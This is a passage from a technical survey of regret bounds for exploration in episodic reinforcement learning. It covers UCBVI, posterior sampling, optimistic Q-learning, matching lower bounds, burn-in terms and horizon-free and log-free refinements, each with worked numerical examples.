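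The bounds for FOCUS and PMEVI-DT still assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it is bound to leave for good whatever it does. This allows for unreachable states but excludes traps. FOCUS also has a bound that needs no such assumption, but it applies to a different measure, called γ-regret. This measure compares the agent's reward at each step with what the best policy could earn from the agent's current state, counting later rewards for less. An agent that enters a dead end has low γ-regret as long as it does as well as it can from there, even if it could have earned far more by staying out.

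## How optimistic algorithms reach the square-root rate, 2013 to 2018

When an environment resets after every episode, the agent loses at most one episode's reward to a mistake. It can risk experimenting, but it still has to experiment in the right places. Suppose a chain has 20 states with two actions in each, and the only reward comes after 20 right choices in a row. An agent that chooses at random completes the chain about once in 2²⁰ episodes, or roughly once in a million.

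ε-greedy exploration, the most common method in practice, does no better here. The agent usually takes the action that looks best, but in a small fraction ε of steps it picks one at random. Until it has seen the reward, no action on the chain looks better than any other, so it is still guessing. The agent does much worse if each step forward carries a small penalty, because once it has learned about the penalty, it prefers the wrong action in every state. With ε at 10%, it then takes the right action only 5% of the time and completes the chain about once in 10²⁶ episodes. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) describes a similar lock that needs the right one of A actions at each of the first H/2 steps. If the agent's value estimates all start at zero, none of them changes until it has opened the lock once, which takes about A^(H/2) episodes.

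Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call this kind of random deviation "dithering". A dithering agent keeps repeating actions it already knows to be bad. It also lacks what they call "deep exploration", the ability to commit to a series of steps to reach a place where there is something to learn.

The chain can make dithering look better than it is if the right action is the same in every state, as in the usual version of the benchmark. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) reports that a neural network with ε-greedy exploration solves that version, because networks tend to generalise and easily learn to choose the same action in every state. The paper's main experiments therefore randomise which action is right in each state.

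### The UCBVI algorithm

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm that explores deeply and reaches the best possible rate in long runs. Its name, UCBVI, stands for "upper confidence bound value iteration", and value iteration is the standard way of planning backwards in a known MDP. They assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode. The version below lets them differ from step to step, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also does. The agent knows the rewards but not the transitions. In each episode it does the following:

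1. For every step h, state s and action a, it looks up n, the number of times it has taken that action in that state at that step.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities from its records. If 30 out of 100 tries led to a certain state, the estimated probability of that state is 0.3.
3. It computes a bonus of about H/√n for each combination of step, state and action.
4. It plans backwards from the last step. For each action it computes Q = reward + average estimated value of the next state + bonus, and the estimated value of a state is the highest Q among its actions. No estimate may exceed H, and an action that the agent has never tried gets exactly H.
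5. It plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest Q, and adds the results to its records.

UCRL2 searches through all plausible models. UCBVI instead plans with a single estimated model and adds an optimistic bonus directly to the values, much as UCB1 does for slot machines. Each episode of UCBVI therefore takes about as much computation as solving a known MDP.

Backward planning produces deep exploration. An untried action at the end of the chain has a Q of 20, and planning passes this high value back to the states that lead there, so the agent will go through ten familiar states to try it. With H = 20, the bonus falls to 2 after 100 tries and to 1 after 400, so the agent gradually stops choosing an action that keeps failing.

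### Why the estimates stay above the true values

The proof first shows that, with high probability, no estimate is ever below the true optimal value. It works backwards through the episode. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so the estimate and the true value are both zero. Now suppose the estimates for step h + 1 are all high enough. The estimate for an action at step h uses those values, so it is at least

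reward + average of V* under the estimated model + bonus.

The true optimal value of the action is the reward plus the average of V* under the true probabilities. The estimate can therefore be too low only if the estimated average of V* is below the true one by more than the bonus. The estimated average comes from n observed next states, each with a value between 0 and H, so by Hoeffding's inequality its error is at most about H/√n, the size of the bonus. A logarithmic factor in the bonus makes this hold for every combination and every n at once.

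This argument works because V* does not depend on the agent's data. The proof for UCRL2 has to allow for the total error in all S transition probabilities, which is about √(S/n). Azar and colleagues need only the error in one average, which is about H/√n regardless of the number of states. This removes a factor of √S from the regret.

### Adding up the bonuses

The estimated value at the start of an episode is at least V*, so the regret in that episode is at most the estimate minus the true value of the agent's policy. Both values are for the same policy, so one can compare them step by step along the agent's path. At each step, the difference grows by the bonus and by the error in the estimated average, which is no larger than the bonus. The regret in an episode is thus at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the path. An episode with high regret must therefore include actions with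 large bonuses, and taking those actions makes their bonuses smaller.

To total the bonuses over all episodes, consider one combination of step, state and action that the agent visits N times. Its bonuses are H times

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N.

Each term 1/√n is at most 2(√n − √(n−1)). Adding these differences from n = 1 to N leaves only 2√N, because the other terms cancel, so the sum of 1/√n is at most 2√N. For 10,000 visits, the sum is about 198.5 and the bound is 200. The regret bound contains a square root because the error in an average falls like 1/√n, and the sum of these errors over N visits grows like √N.

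There are HSA combinations, and together they receive HE visits, one for each step of each episode. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the √N terms is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and it is then √(HSA × HE), or H√(SAE). Multiplying by the H in the bonus gives H²√(SAE). The regret with the simple bonus is therefore of order

√(H⁴SAE).

In the small example with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this is about 632,000 after a million episodes, compared with 200,000 for the standard bound.

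Two smaller terms complete the proof. The first, about √(H³E), comes from chance differences between the agent's actual path and the expected one, and does not depend on S or A. The second arises because the agent plans with its own value estimates instead of V*, and those estimates depend on the same data as the estimated model. Azar and colleagues handle the difference between the estimates and V* separately. Part of it enlarges the gap carried over from the next step by a factor of 1 + 1/H, which compounds over H steps to less than e, about 2.7. The rest is of order SH²/n per visit. The sum of 1/n grows only logarithmically, so over all HSA combinations of step, state and action, this part adds about S²AH³ to the regret, almost regardless of the number of episodes.

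### Saving a factor of √H with the variance

The simple bonus is sized as if the next state's value could be anywhere between 0 and H at every step. But the value can't swing that widely at every step of a single episode. Suppose the first transition decides, with equal chances, whether the agent will collect 8 or nothing. The variance of the next state's value is then 16 at the first step and zero at all later ones, because nothing remains uncertain. If instead a separate coin toss at each step decides one unit of reward, the variance is only 1/4 each time. Osband and Van Roy (2016) explain in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent that has just moved to a state with almost no value cannot move anywhere much worse in the same episode.

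If rewards are fixed, the law of total variance implies that the expected sum of the variances of the next state's value over an episode equals the variance of the total reward. That variance is at most H², because the total reward lies between 0 and H. Bounding the variance at each of the H steps by H² would give a total of H³.

Bernstein's inequality turns the smaller variance into a smaller bonus. When the values in an average have variance σ², the error after n observations is about σ/√n, plus a term of order H/n that soon becomes unimportant. The second version of UCBVI uses a bonus of this form. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of σ/√n over all visits is at most

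√(sum of σ²) × √(sum of 1/n).

The sum of σ² is at most about H²E, since each of the E episodes contributes at most H² on average. The sum of 1/n is about HSA times a logarithm. The square root of their product gives the standard bound, √(H³SAE) up to logarithms.

The agent doesn't know V*, so it has to use the variance of its own estimates, which can be far too small. At the beginning every estimate is H, so their variance is zero even if the true values differ widely. Azar and colleagues add another term to the bonus to compensate. To show that the term is large enough, they first bound the regret the agent can have incurred from each state separately, then use this bound to show that its estimates there are close to V*.

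### The burn-in

Because Azar and colleagues assume the same transition probabilities at every step, their bound is smaller by a factor of √H. The regret is of order √(HSAT), which is √(H²SAE), when the total number of steps T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H. In the small example, H³S³A is four million steps, or 400,000 episodes. Before that, the term that doesn't grow with E is larger than the square-root term. When transitions differ from step to step, Chen and colleagues give the corresponding bound as √(H³SAE) + S²AH³. The square-root term is larger only after about H³S³A *episodes*, which is four million in the example. They trace this long burn-in to the proof step that replaces the agent's estimates with V*, because the two can be far apart early on.

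The theorem's large constants make it much weaker for runs of ordinary length. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, proved a version with smaller constants. With δ at 1%, their bound for the small example still exceeds 10 per episode, the most the agent can lose, for roughly the first 11 billion episodes. They also found and corrected an error in the original paper, whose burn-in condition for the simple bonus was too short by a factor of H.

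The algorithm does far better than this in experiments. Drago and colleagues ran it for up to a million episodes on randomly generated MDPs with three states and three actions. The variance bonus clearly did best, while regret under the simple bonus only began to level off at a million episodes. They also used RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent must swim against a current that often pushes it back. With five states and ten steps, UCBVI with the variance bonus showed clearly sublinear regret. MVP, a later algorithm whose guarantee has no burn-in, did not show sublinear regret in the same number of episodes, because the constants in its bonus are larger.

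In the same experiments, reducing the main part of the optimistic agent's bonus by a factor of √2 cut the regret on RiverSwim almost in half. The designer sets the bonus from the inequality used in the proof, so a loose inequality makes the agent explore more than it needs to.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) explores without a bonus by having the agent act on a random guess about its environment. Malcolm Strens proposed it in 2000 as an extension of Thompson's 1933 method for bandits. The agent starts with a prior over possible MDPs. Before each episode, it draws one MDP from the posterior, which is the prior updated with everything it has seen. It then computes the best policy for that MDP and follows it for the whole episode.

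An action the agent has rarely tried leads to different outcomes in different sampled MDPs. When the agent draws one in which the action leads to a large reward, it tries the action. As data accumulate, the samples become more alike and the agent stops experimenting. The agent needs to keep the same sample for the whole episode, because exploring a chain of states requires many consistent choices. Osband and colleagues point out that a 1998 method did not explore deeply because it drew new values at every step.

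*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* gave the first regret bound for PSRL in 2013. The proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the true MDP and the sampled MDP have the same probability distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. An optimistic algorithm uses a bonus to ensure that its estimate is at least V*. PSRL's estimate equals V* only on average, but this is enough to bound Bayesian regret.

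The expected regret in an episode is then the difference between what the agent's policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the real one. Both MDPs are probably close to the estimated model wherever the agent has plenty of data, so the difference shrinks as visits increase, and the same sum of 1/√n applies. The confidence sets appear only in the proof, so a loose proof does not make the agent explore too much. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows that this link holds generally for bandit problems, where existing proofs for upper-confidence-bound algorithms translate directly into Bayesian bounds for posterior sampling.

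The 2013 bound holds for any prior and is of order HS√(AT), or equivalently √(H³S²AE). When the transitions are the same at every step, the best possible rate is √(H²SAE), so the bound is too large by a factor of √(HS), which is 10 in the small example.

### Whether sampling beats optimism

In the 2013 paper's simulations, PSRL had much lower regret than UCRL2. Both algorithms ran for 10,000 steps, in episodes of 20 steps, on a six-state RiverSwim and on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. PSRL's regret on RiverSwim was about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2. On the random MDPs it was about 10,400, compared with 59,200. Without resets, PSRL's regret on RiverSwim was about 1/34 of UCRL2's.

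Osband and Van Roy tried to explain the difference. They proved that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the bound for any optimistic algorithm whose proof follows the usual pattern, in which the algorithm builds a set of plausible MDPs and chooses a policy for the best of them. They argued that practical optimistic algorithms are too optimistic because they allow for the worst error in every state separately.

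Their example is an agent that moves at random to one of many states, half of which give a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0. The value of the starting state is 0.5, and after 1,000 episodes the average reward is within about 0.016 of this. With 100 such states, the agent has visited each about ten times. If it adds a bonus of about 1/√10, or 0.32, to each state's reward, it overestimates the starting value by about 0.32. Errors in the individual estimates would partly cancel, but the bonuses don't because they are all positive. The errors in a sampled MDP also partly cancel, since some of its rewards are too high and others too low.

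An optimistic agent could avoid this by considering only combinations of errors that are plausible together. Osband and Van Roy warned that finding the best policy over such a set might take too much computation, as in a related bandit problem where the search is NP-hard. They expected any optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as PSRL to have this difficulty. The next year UCBVI, which Osband helped develop, reached the best worst-case rate with ordinary backward planning. The prediction was therefore too pessimistic about worst-case rates in small MDPs, although bonuses can still add up as in the example.

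Osband and Van Roy also improved the Bayesian bound for PSRL to H√(SAT), or √(H³SAE), for a common type of prior that treats each state and action independently. They conjectured that the true rate was √(HSAT), and tested this on chains of N states with N steps per episode, for N up to 100. They measured how many episodes each algorithm needed before its average regret fell to 0.1. The known and conjectured bounds predict how this time should grow with the length of the chain:

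| Algorithm | Bound | Predicted learning time | If the chain doubles in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | HS√(AT) | N⁵ | 32 times as long |
| Gaussian PSRL | H√(SAT) | N⁴ | 16 times as long |
| PSRL | √(HSAT) | N³ | 8 times as long |
| Random choices | none | 2^N | squared |

Gaussian PSRL simplifies PSRL by adding random noise to the value estimates instead of sampling a whole MDP. The measured times matched the predictions almost exactly, and both sampling algorithms found the best policy in all ten runs at every length. These results are good evidence for the conjectured rate on one family of problems. They are weaker evidence that sampling beats optimism in general, because the optimistic algorithm tested was UCRL2, which uses loose confidence sets that UCBVI avoids.

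The theory for PSRL took longer because nobody could carry over the proof for UCBVI, whose computed values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, use a different argument that compares both the true MDP and the sampled one with the model estimated from the data. In each comparison, the transition probabilities are paired with the optimal values of the same MDP, so the error is again that of a single average. The remaining term involves the difference between the two sets of values. Only this term carries an extra factor of √S, and they show that it shrinks quickly enough to keep that factor from appearing in the square-root term.

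Their bound holds for any prior and is √(H³SAE) plus a term of order S²AH². This is the best possible rate when transitions differ from step to step. Osband and Van Roy's conjecture was about transitions that stay the same throughout the episode. In that case the theorem gives the same bound, which is a factor of √H above the best rate.

The choice between the two methods now depends less on rates. UCBVI's guarantee holds for every MDP, while PSRL's covers only Bayesian regret. PSRL has no bonus to tune, but the designer must supply a prior, and sampling exactly from the posterior can be difficult unless the prior has a convenient form.

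### Q-learning with bonuses

UCBVI and the usual form of PSRL store an estimate of every transition probability. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps per episode, that is a billion numbers. Q-learning, which goes back to Watkins's 1989 thesis, stores only a million, the estimated value Q of each action in each state at each step. It is called model-free because it never estimates where actions lead. Until 2018, the only regret bound for a model-free algorithm in this setting grew like T^(4/5), and researchers did not know whether learning without a model had to be slower.

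Jin and colleagues showed that it does not have to be, at least in its dependence on the number of episodes. Their agent sets every Q to H at the start and always takes the action with the highest Q. After it takes an action for the t-th time in a given state and step, and sees the next state, it updates that one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + estimated value of next state + bonus).

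The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest observation gets, and here it is

α = (H + 1)/(H + t).

Setting α = 1/t would make Q the plain average of everything observed so far, giving the less accurate early observations as much weight as later ones. Each observation includes the estimated value of the next state at the time, and the early estimates were close to H and far too high. UCBVI can recompute all its values from the stored model whenever the later estimates improve, but Q-learning has no model, so old estimates remain in the average until newer ones outweigh them.

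With H = 10 and 1,000 visits, the learning rate of Jin and colleagues gives about 68% of the weight to the last 100 visits and only 0.05% to the first 500, whereas a plain average would give them 10% and 50%. A rate of 1/√t would favor recent visits too heavily, giving the last 100 about 96% of the weight. In longer runs, it would concentrate the weight on an ever smaller share of the visits, making the estimate too noisy.

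The proof depends on the exact form of the learning rate, which determines how much errors grow over the H steps of an episode. An error in the estimated value at step h + 1 enters the estimate at step h once, then affects that estimate on every later visit with gradually falling weight. Under the rate (H + 1)/(H + t), these weights add up to exactly 1 + 1/H, so passing through H steps enlarges an error by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e. Under 1/t, an error from the first visit has total weight 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like the logarithm of the number of visits. The proof would then have to allow errors to grow by a factor of about (log E)^H over H steps, which is exponential in the episode length.

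Forgetting old data makes the average less accurate. When it relies mainly on the last t/H visits, its error is about H/√(t/H), or √(H³/t), instead of H/√t. The bonus must therefore be √H times larger, which increases the regret by the same factor. Jin and colleagues prove a regret bound of √(H⁴SAT) with this simple bonus. A bonus based on the variance of the next state's value improves the bound to √(H³SAT), for the same reason as in UCBVI.

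The table restates these bounds in terms of episodes, for transitions that differ from step to step. The last two columns are for the small example and omit constants, logarithms and burn-in terms.

| Algorithm | Regret | After a million episodes | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, simple bonus | √(H⁴SAE) | 632,000 | 4,000 |
| UCBVI, variance bonus | √(H³SAE) | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| PSRL (Bayesian regret) | √(H³SAE) | 200,000 | 4,000 |
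| Q-learning, simple bonus | √(H⁵SAE) | 2,000,000 | 400 |
| Q-learning, variance bonus | √(H⁴SAE) | 632,000 | 400 |

The better bound for Q-learning also has a burn-in term of √(H⁹S³A³), which is eight million in the example. Because of this term, the simple bonus has the smaller regret bound for about the first 34 million episodes. Jin and colleagues could not tell whether the method actually incurs this extra regret or the term comes from a weakness in their proof.

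*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) replaces the bonus with a random draw from a bell curve around each Q. Its bound, H²√(SAT), is the same as the one Jin and colleagues obtained with the simple bonus. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any model-free algorithm can match the best model-based ones at every length of training while still using less memory.

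## Lower bounds and the algorithms that match them, 2016 to 2026

UCBVI and posterior sampling both reach a regret of order √(H³SAE) in long runs. Proving that no algorithm can do better requires a family of MDPs on which every algorithm incurs about that much regret. For years, researchers relied on the rich and poor states that Jaksch and colleagues had designed for a single run without resets. Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, credit the lower bound of √(HSAT), or √(H²SAE), to Jaksch and colleagues and to separate work by Osband and Van Roy in 2016. Jin and colleagues argued in 2018 that the bound rises to √(H³SAE) when transitions may differ from step to step, but only sketched the proof.

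Tian, Qian and Sra (2020), in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, found that directly extending the old construction from one long run to many short episodes gives only √(HSAT/log T), because the resets weaken the bound by a logarithmic factor. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues designed a new family of MDPs for the episodic setting and gave a complete proof.

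### One good choice among many

A small member of the family has 8 states, 4 actions and 12 steps per episode. The agent starts in a waiting room, which it can leave at any of the first four steps. It then enters a hall, where each action leads to a different room. In that room it takes one more action, which sends it to a good or bad state with equal probability, and it stays in that state until the episode ends. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per step from step 7 onwards, or 6 in total. The agent always reaches the good or bad state by step 7, so it loses nothing by waiting.

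The agent chooses one of 4 departure times, one of 4 rooms and one of 4 final actions, so there are 64 combinations. One combination leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others do so with probability 1/2. Each episode tests one combination and ends in a win or a loss, so the problem is equivalent to a 64-armed bandit with a reward of 6 for each win.

Over a million episodes, the agent can test each combination about 15,600 times. The observed frequency of wins is typically off by about 0.004, so an ε of 0.0028 is too small to detect reliably. An agent that never uses the special combination loses 6 × 0.0028, or about 0.017, per episode, and about 16,700 in total. The proof shows that every algorithm must lose at least about 8,200, roughly half of this total, for at least one of the 64 possible locations of the special combination.

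To show this, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues compare each MDP with a reference MDP that has no special combination. In the reference MDP, the agent uses each of the 64 combinations in 1/64 of the episodes on average. Making one of them special changes the agent's data only when it uses that combination, and each use provides very little evidence of the change (a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 4ε²). This limits how much the agent can shift its behaviour. Averaged over the 64 possible locations of the special combination, the agent uses it in at most about 51% of episodes.

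In general there are about HSA combinations, ignoring constants, and the agent can try each about E/(HSA) times. An advantage of about √(HSA/E) therefore goes unnoticed. The prize is about H, so missing it for E episodes costs

H × √(HSA/E) × E = √(H³SAE).

The theorem states that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which expected regret is at least √(H³SAE)/118, if E is at least HSA. In shorter runs the agent cannot try every combination once, and its worst-case regret is of order HE, a constant fraction of all the reward available.

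The states must also be close enough for the agent to reach within an episode. When S is very large compared with the episode length H, the theorem replaces S with A^(H/3 − 2). With 4 actions and 12 steps, this is 16, so having more than 16 states does not raise the lower bound.

### Why the exponent of H is three or two

Two of the three factors of H under the square root come from the size of the prize, which is squared when it moves inside the root. The third comes from the number of combinations, because the special action works at only one step of the episode and an agent that tests it at step 3 learns nothing about step 4.

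If the transitions are the same at every step, timing no longer matters, so Darwiche Domingues and colleagues remove the waiting room. This leaves 16 combinations in the small version and about SA in general. The undetectable advantage shrinks to about √(SA/E), and the regret becomes H√(SAE), or √(H²SAE).

The same MDPs give a lower bound on the number of episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ. It is of order H³SA log(1/δ)/ε², and again H³ becomes H² if the transitions don't depend on the step.

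### Shortening the burn-in

After UCBVI achieved the best rate for long runs, the remaining gap between what algorithms guaranteed and what was possible was mostly in shorter runs. The lower bound allows a useful guarantee after about HSA episodes, which is 400 in the small example with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. The second term in UCBVI's guarantee gives it a burn-in of about four million episodes.

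Zanette and Brunskill's algorithm, EULER, improved the guarantee by making it depend on how much the outcomes of actions vary. Its bonus uses estimated variances, and to allow for errors in them, it computes both an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each state's value. The true optimal value lies between the two with high probability. EULER uses the difference between them to estimate how far off the variance could be, and adds a matching amount to the bonus. Its regret is at most about √(QSAT) plus a second term, where Q is the largest variance of the reward and next-state value for any action. The agent does not need to know Q. If every action has a single certain outcome, Q is zero and the main term disappears. In the worst case, EULER has the same main term as UCBVI and a somewhat larger second term.

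MVP, short for "monotonic value propagation", shortened the burn-in considerably. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) chose the constants in its bonus so that raising the estimate of a later state never lowers the estimate of an earlier one. Without suitable constants, a variance-based bonus can lower it. Suppose an action leads with equal chances to a state worth 8 or a state worth nothing. The average and the standard deviation are both 4. If the agent has tried the action four times and adds a bonus of four standard errors, it values the action at 4 + 8 = 12. If it then raises its estimate of the worthless state to 8, the average rises to 8, but the variance and the bonus fall to zero, so the action's estimated value drops from 12 to 8.

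*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the second terms in the regret bounds of these and other algorithms when transitions differ from step to step. The last column below shows when the √E term overtakes the second term in the small example, ignoring constants and logarithms. UCBMQ and Q-EarlySettled-Advantage are variants of Q-learning.

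| Algorithm | Second term | Episodes until the √E term is larger |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | S²AH³ | 4 million |
| EULER | S²AH³ + S^1.5 AH^3.5 | 16 million |
| MVP | S²AH² | 40,000 |
| UCBMQ | SAH⁴ | 4 million |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | SAH⁶ | 40 billion |

MVP's burn-in grows with the cube of the number of states. UCBMQ's grows linearly with the number of states but with the fifth power of the episode length. With 1,000 states instead of 10, MVP needs 40 billion episodes and UCBMQ needs 400 million, while the lower bound allows for 40,000. Nobody knew what regret was achievable between 40,000 and 400 million episodes.

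### How the burn-in disappeared

UCBVI has a long burn-in because it estimates transitions and values from the same data, whereas the standard inequalities for averages require values that do not depend on the data.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a way to separate the two. Their argument treats all the outcomes as if they had been drawn in advance, so that each combination of step, state and action has a list of next states. Whenever the agent uses a combination, it reads the next entry on that list. The estimated values at step 6 depend only on the lists for steps 6 and later, so they are independent of the lists for step 5. The only remaining link is how far the agent has read in each list, because that depends on everything it has seen.

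The standard inequalities would apply if the reading positions were fixed in advance, so one can prove the bound for each possible history of reading positions and add up the failure probabilities. UCBVI has far too many possible histories for this to work, because it updates its model after every episode.

The 2023 algorithm is a modified MVP that updates its estimate for a combination only when the number of visits reaches a power of two. Each estimate therefore changes at most about 20 times in a million episodes. The proof only has to track which update each combination has reached in each episode, a record that Zhang, Chen and colleagues call a profile. The number of possible profiles is still enormous, but the bound depends on its logarithm, which is only about HSA(log E)². To keep the batches of visits between updates separate, the agent estimates each combination from only its newest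 completed batch, which contains between a quarter and a half of the visits so far.

For every number of episodes, the resulting regret is of order √(H³SAE) or HE, whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. This matches the lower bound and confirms a conjecture Ménard and colleagues made in 2021. Ignoring logarithms, the guarantee for the small example becomes informative after 400 episodes.

### Bounds that do not depend on the length of the episode

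Much of the dependence on H exists only because a longer episode has more reward to lose. If the total reward in an episode is never more than 1, and the transitions are the same at every step, the lower bound falls from √(H²SAE) to √(SAE). This is also the lower bound for a contextual bandit, in which each round ends after the agent sees one of S situations and chooses one of A actions. This left open whether planning over many steps makes learning harder.

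*Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) reviews work on how regret depends on H. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that regret must grow at least as fast as some power of H. EULER partly refuted this in 2019. When the total reward is at most 1, the main term of its regret bound is √(SAE), and only the second term grows with a power of H. In 2020 Wang and colleagues found a method that needs a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of H, but it takes too much computation to run. MVP is computationally efficient and has a regret bound of √(SAE) + S²A, multiplied by logarithms that include log H.

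A factor of log H matters in practice only for extremely long episodes, but theorists wanted to know whether it was necessary. It comes partly from summing 1/n over all visits to an action, a step in nearly every proof of this kind. An agent can visit the same action up to HE times, so the sum can reach log(HE). If H were 2^E, the sum would be about as large as E, and the bound would be useless.

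The 2022 algorithm avoids this by collecting enough samples of every action early on. Suppose the best policy for visiting an action visits it U times per episode on average. By Markov's inequality, the agent's total number of visits in E episodes is very likely at most a fixed multiple of UE. If the agent already has a number of samples comparable to U, its count can grow only by a factor that depends on E and not on H, so the sum no longer contains log H. To collect these samples, the agent spends part of an episode getting to the target state and the rest repeating the target action as often as it can.

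This was the first polynomial-time algorithm whose regret bound does not depend on H at all. But the bound is √(S⁹A³E), which is 40,000 times the lower bound for 10 states and 4 actions.

*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reduced the main term to √(SAE), up to logarithms of S, A and E. This was difficult because the optimal value of a state depends on how many steps remain, even when the transitions do not. The estimated transitions must therefore be accurate for H different sets of values at once. Checking each set separately introduces a factor of log H, and requiring accuracy for every possible set introduces a factor of S.

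A state's optimal value never rises as the remaining time shrinks, because rewards can't be negative. If we round all values down to multiples of 0.01, each state's rounded value can fall at most 100 times during an episode. With 10 states, there are then at most 1,001 different sets of rounded values, however many steps the episode has.

Rounding can exaggerate how much the values vary, though. If half the next states are worth 0.0499 and half 0.0501, rounding them down to 0.04 and 0.05 makes the standard deviation 50 times as large. The algorithm therefore treats values near the average as equal to it, and for the others it rounds only their distances from the average. A separate argument accounts for the small variation this ignores.

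The second term in the new bound is S⁸A³, or 6.4 billion for 10 states and 4 actions, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first 6.4 billion episodes. Even with a million steps per episode, where log H is about 14, MVP has the smaller bound until roughly 10¹⁷ episodes (again leaving out constants and other logarithms). The result mainly answers the theoretical question by showing that, in the long run, planning over many steps adds at most logarithmic factors to the worst-case rate.

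This applies only when the transitions are the same at every step. If they can change from step to step, there are H times as many transition distributions to learn, and a factor of √H in the regret is unavoidable even when the total reward is at most 1.

### Why a fixed logarithm costs √log E

By 2025, every upper bound that matched the lower bound for episodic MDPs still had at least one extra logarithm. Zamir and colleagues trace it to the bonus. A typical bonus based on variance is

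√(variance × log(E/δ) / n),

where n is the number of visits and δ is the probability that some estimate is too low. The logarithm makes the estimates optimistic everywhere and throughout training. It is the same on every visit, so it can be taken outside the sum of all the bonuses. What remains is the usual √(H³SAE), now multiplied by √log(E/δ).

A bound on expected regret requires δ to be about 1/E or smaller, so the extra factor is about √log E, or 3.7 for a million episodes.

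Zamir and colleagues argue that a better proof could not remove it, because the bonus is too large. Their evidence is Kalvit and Zeevi's result for UCB1, which makes this very plausible for UCBVI but is not a lower bound for that algorithm.

Lee and Oh had already relaxed the demand for optimism with an approach they call quasi-optimism. Zamir and colleagues list Lee and Oh's EQO (2025) and its successor EQO+ (2026) as the main exceptions to the usual practice of keeping every estimate above the true value with high probability. EQO+ also has a guarantee that holds for every confidence level at once. The expected regret of both algorithms still contains a factor of √log E, along with a logarithm of HSA.

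### A bonus whose logarithm shrinks

The algorithm in *Closing the Log Gap* is called MORE-UCBVI, for "minimax optimal regret in expectation with UCBVI". It plans in the same way as UCBVI but adapts the bonus from MOSS, the bandit rule whose logarithm shrinks as an arm is pulled more often. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the bonus is

√(variance × log(B / (n × variance)) / n), with B = HE/(SA).

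The logarithm never goes below 1. Zamir and colleagues describe B as an exploration budget. In the small example with a million episodes, B is 250,000. For an action with a variance of 10, the logarithm starts at about 10, falls to 3.2 after 1,000 visits, and reaches 1 after about 9,200. If the agent spread its visits evenly, it would visit each combination 25,000 times, so the logarithm would be 1 for most of them.

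To see why this removes √log E from the total, take one combination and split its visits at n = B/variance. Up to this point, the bonuses add up to about √B. The logarithm is large only on the early visits, which contribute little to the sum, so the shrinking logarithm makes the total about 1.4 times what it would be with no logarithm at all. Over all HSA combinations this gives

HSA × √B = √(H³SAE).

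After this point, each bonus is at most variance/√B. The variances along an episode add up to at most about H², as in the proof for UCBVI, so over E episodes these later bonuses total about

H²E/√B = √(H³SAE).

A larger budget B would increase the first sum and reduce the second, and B = HE/(SA) balances them. The variance has to be inside the logarithm, because otherwise the early bonuses for one combination would add up to √(variance × B), which can be H times as much.

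### Keeping low estimates from spreading

With smaller bonuses, some of the agent's estimates will fall below the true optimal values. The usual proof that estimates are high enough works backwards through the episode and requires every later estimate to be high enough too, so one low estimate makes the proof fail. An agent that undervalues a good state may also stop visiting it and never correct its mistake.

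Zamir and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing argument with a quantitative one. Their stability lemma bounds how far an action's estimate can fall short when the estimates for the next states are too low. The shortfall is at most the action's own new error plus (1 + 1/(16H)) times the average shortfall of the next states. The full proof uses a slightly larger factor, 1 + 1/(4H). Compounded over all H steps, this factor is less than 1.3, so a shortfall near the end of an episode reaches the start almost unchanged.

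The proof also takes its average with the true transition probabilities, because with the estimated ones the weights would depend on the same data as the errors. Switching to the true probabilities uses up half of the bonus. The shortfall at the start of an episode is then at most about a weighted sum of the errors at each combination, where each weight is the probability that the *best* policy uses that combination. These weights do not depend on what the agent has seen.

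It is therefore enough to show that each error is small on average. The agent no longer needs a guarantee that all HSA estimates are high enough at the same time, which made the fixed logarithm necessary. A new inequality, which holds for every number of visits at once, limits the average error to about variance/√B. The variances along the best policy's path again add up to at most about H², so the shortfalls together add about H²E/√B, or √(H³SAE), to the regret, the same as the bonuses.

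The full theorem bounds expected regret by

O(√(H³SAE) + H³S²A(log E)²).

For long enough runs, this matches the lower bound up to a constant, with no logarithm in the main term. The agent must know E in advance to set the budget. If it repeats the procedure several times and tests the resulting policies, the number of episodes it needs also matches the lower bound for finding a good policy, but only when the required accuracy is very high. In the small example, the policy has to be within about 0.002 of the best, out of a possible 10.

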